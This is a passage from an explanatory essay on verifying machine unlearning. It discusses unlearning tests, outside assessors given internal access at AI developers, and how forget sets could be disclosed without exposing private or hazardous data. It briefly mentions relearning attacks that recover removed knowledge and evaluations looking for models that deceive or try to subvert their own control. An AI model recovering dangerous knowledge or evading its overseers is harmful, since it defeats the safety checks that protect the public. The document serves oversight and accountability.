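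Methods based on retraining or fine-tuning passed the test. Methods that make the model worse at the forget set, such as gradient ascent, failed to remove the data and damaged performance. Methods that use the slopes and curvature of the loss to estimate and cancel the data's influence also failed, even with a formal certificate. Ye and colleagues report that the test resists fake unlearning and works well on large language models.

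Relying on process alone is risky, because the failed certificates show that a developer can run an approved algorithm correctly and still not remove the data. But some methods passed the test even though the target data remained in the original dataset, so the test measures what information a model appears to retain, not what the developer did. Results can also depend on the material being unlearned. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) recovered noticeably more from models that had unlearned real people than from models that had unlearned TOFU's invented authors.

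These doubts need not worry the virology supplier. If it really removed virology, it can pass a fair test of that removal, because the test does not cover phones.

### Access for outside assessors

An assessor inside the company could look for files that the supplier did not offer, such as a second forget set, an earlier version of the model or a message asking an engineer to protect a business partner. Such files are the only evidence discussed here that could directly show who authorised a removal and why.

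Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, makes the general case for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that checking a model shortly before release is not enough, partly because many risks depend on the procedures and controls around the model.

Two leading developers have begun to give outside assessors internal access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. The company said that some training information is too sensitive to publish, so it would let evaluators examine it and report their conclusions. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the six METR researchers have company laptops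 and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. Under that promise, METR could probably see unlearning records if it asked for them. However, its job is to assess safety risks and practices, so it might never look for a commercial favour. Gyges (2026) quotes the promise in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and also doubts METR's independence, citing its staff's social ties to AI companies and Anthropic's power to withdraw METR's access.

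OpenAI's programme is narrower. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work there for four months, with "scoped rules of access", studying training, evaluations and internal use for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviours such as deception. Neither task requires a search for undeclared forget sets, though Apollo's work on training could reveal one.

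Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access. Safety researchers think the programme falls far short of this, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the choice of assessors. Apollo has also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Without such an explanation, customers could take a favourable report as clearance for things nobody examined.

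### Disclosure, privacy and dangerous lists

Privacy law covers only part of the problem. The GDPR's right to deletion doesn't apply to general knowledge of virology or information about a phone's faults, and it doesn't require developers to publish what they delete. It is less clear whether any other law or any developer's policy now requires a public list of unlearned topics. Developers may voluntarily disclose little even about more basic matters. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index of how much AI developers disclose, gave OpenAI zero for explaining how it acquires training data.

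Publishing the records in full would do harm, both by naming the people whose data had been deleted and by showing attackers which topics the developer considered most dangerous. Attackers might then use relearning attacks to recover that knowledge from the model.

A developer could instead publish the forget set's broad categories and a digital fingerprint of the complete file, and show the file only to an assessor. The assessor could then confirm that nobody had changed the file since the model's release. The developer would need to mix random data into the fingerprint, because otherwise anyone could test a guess, such as a patient's name, by computing its fingerprint and looking for a match. The fingerprint would not rule out a second file.

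The reasons for secrecy apply to some topics more than others. Reports that a phone catches fire are neither private nor useful for making a weapon. A disclosure rule could therefore let developers describe personal and hazardous material in broad categories but require them to name every other topic they unlearned. A supplier would then have to make a false statement to hide the battery fires, and an auditor who found the avoidance could compare it with what the supplier had disclosed.
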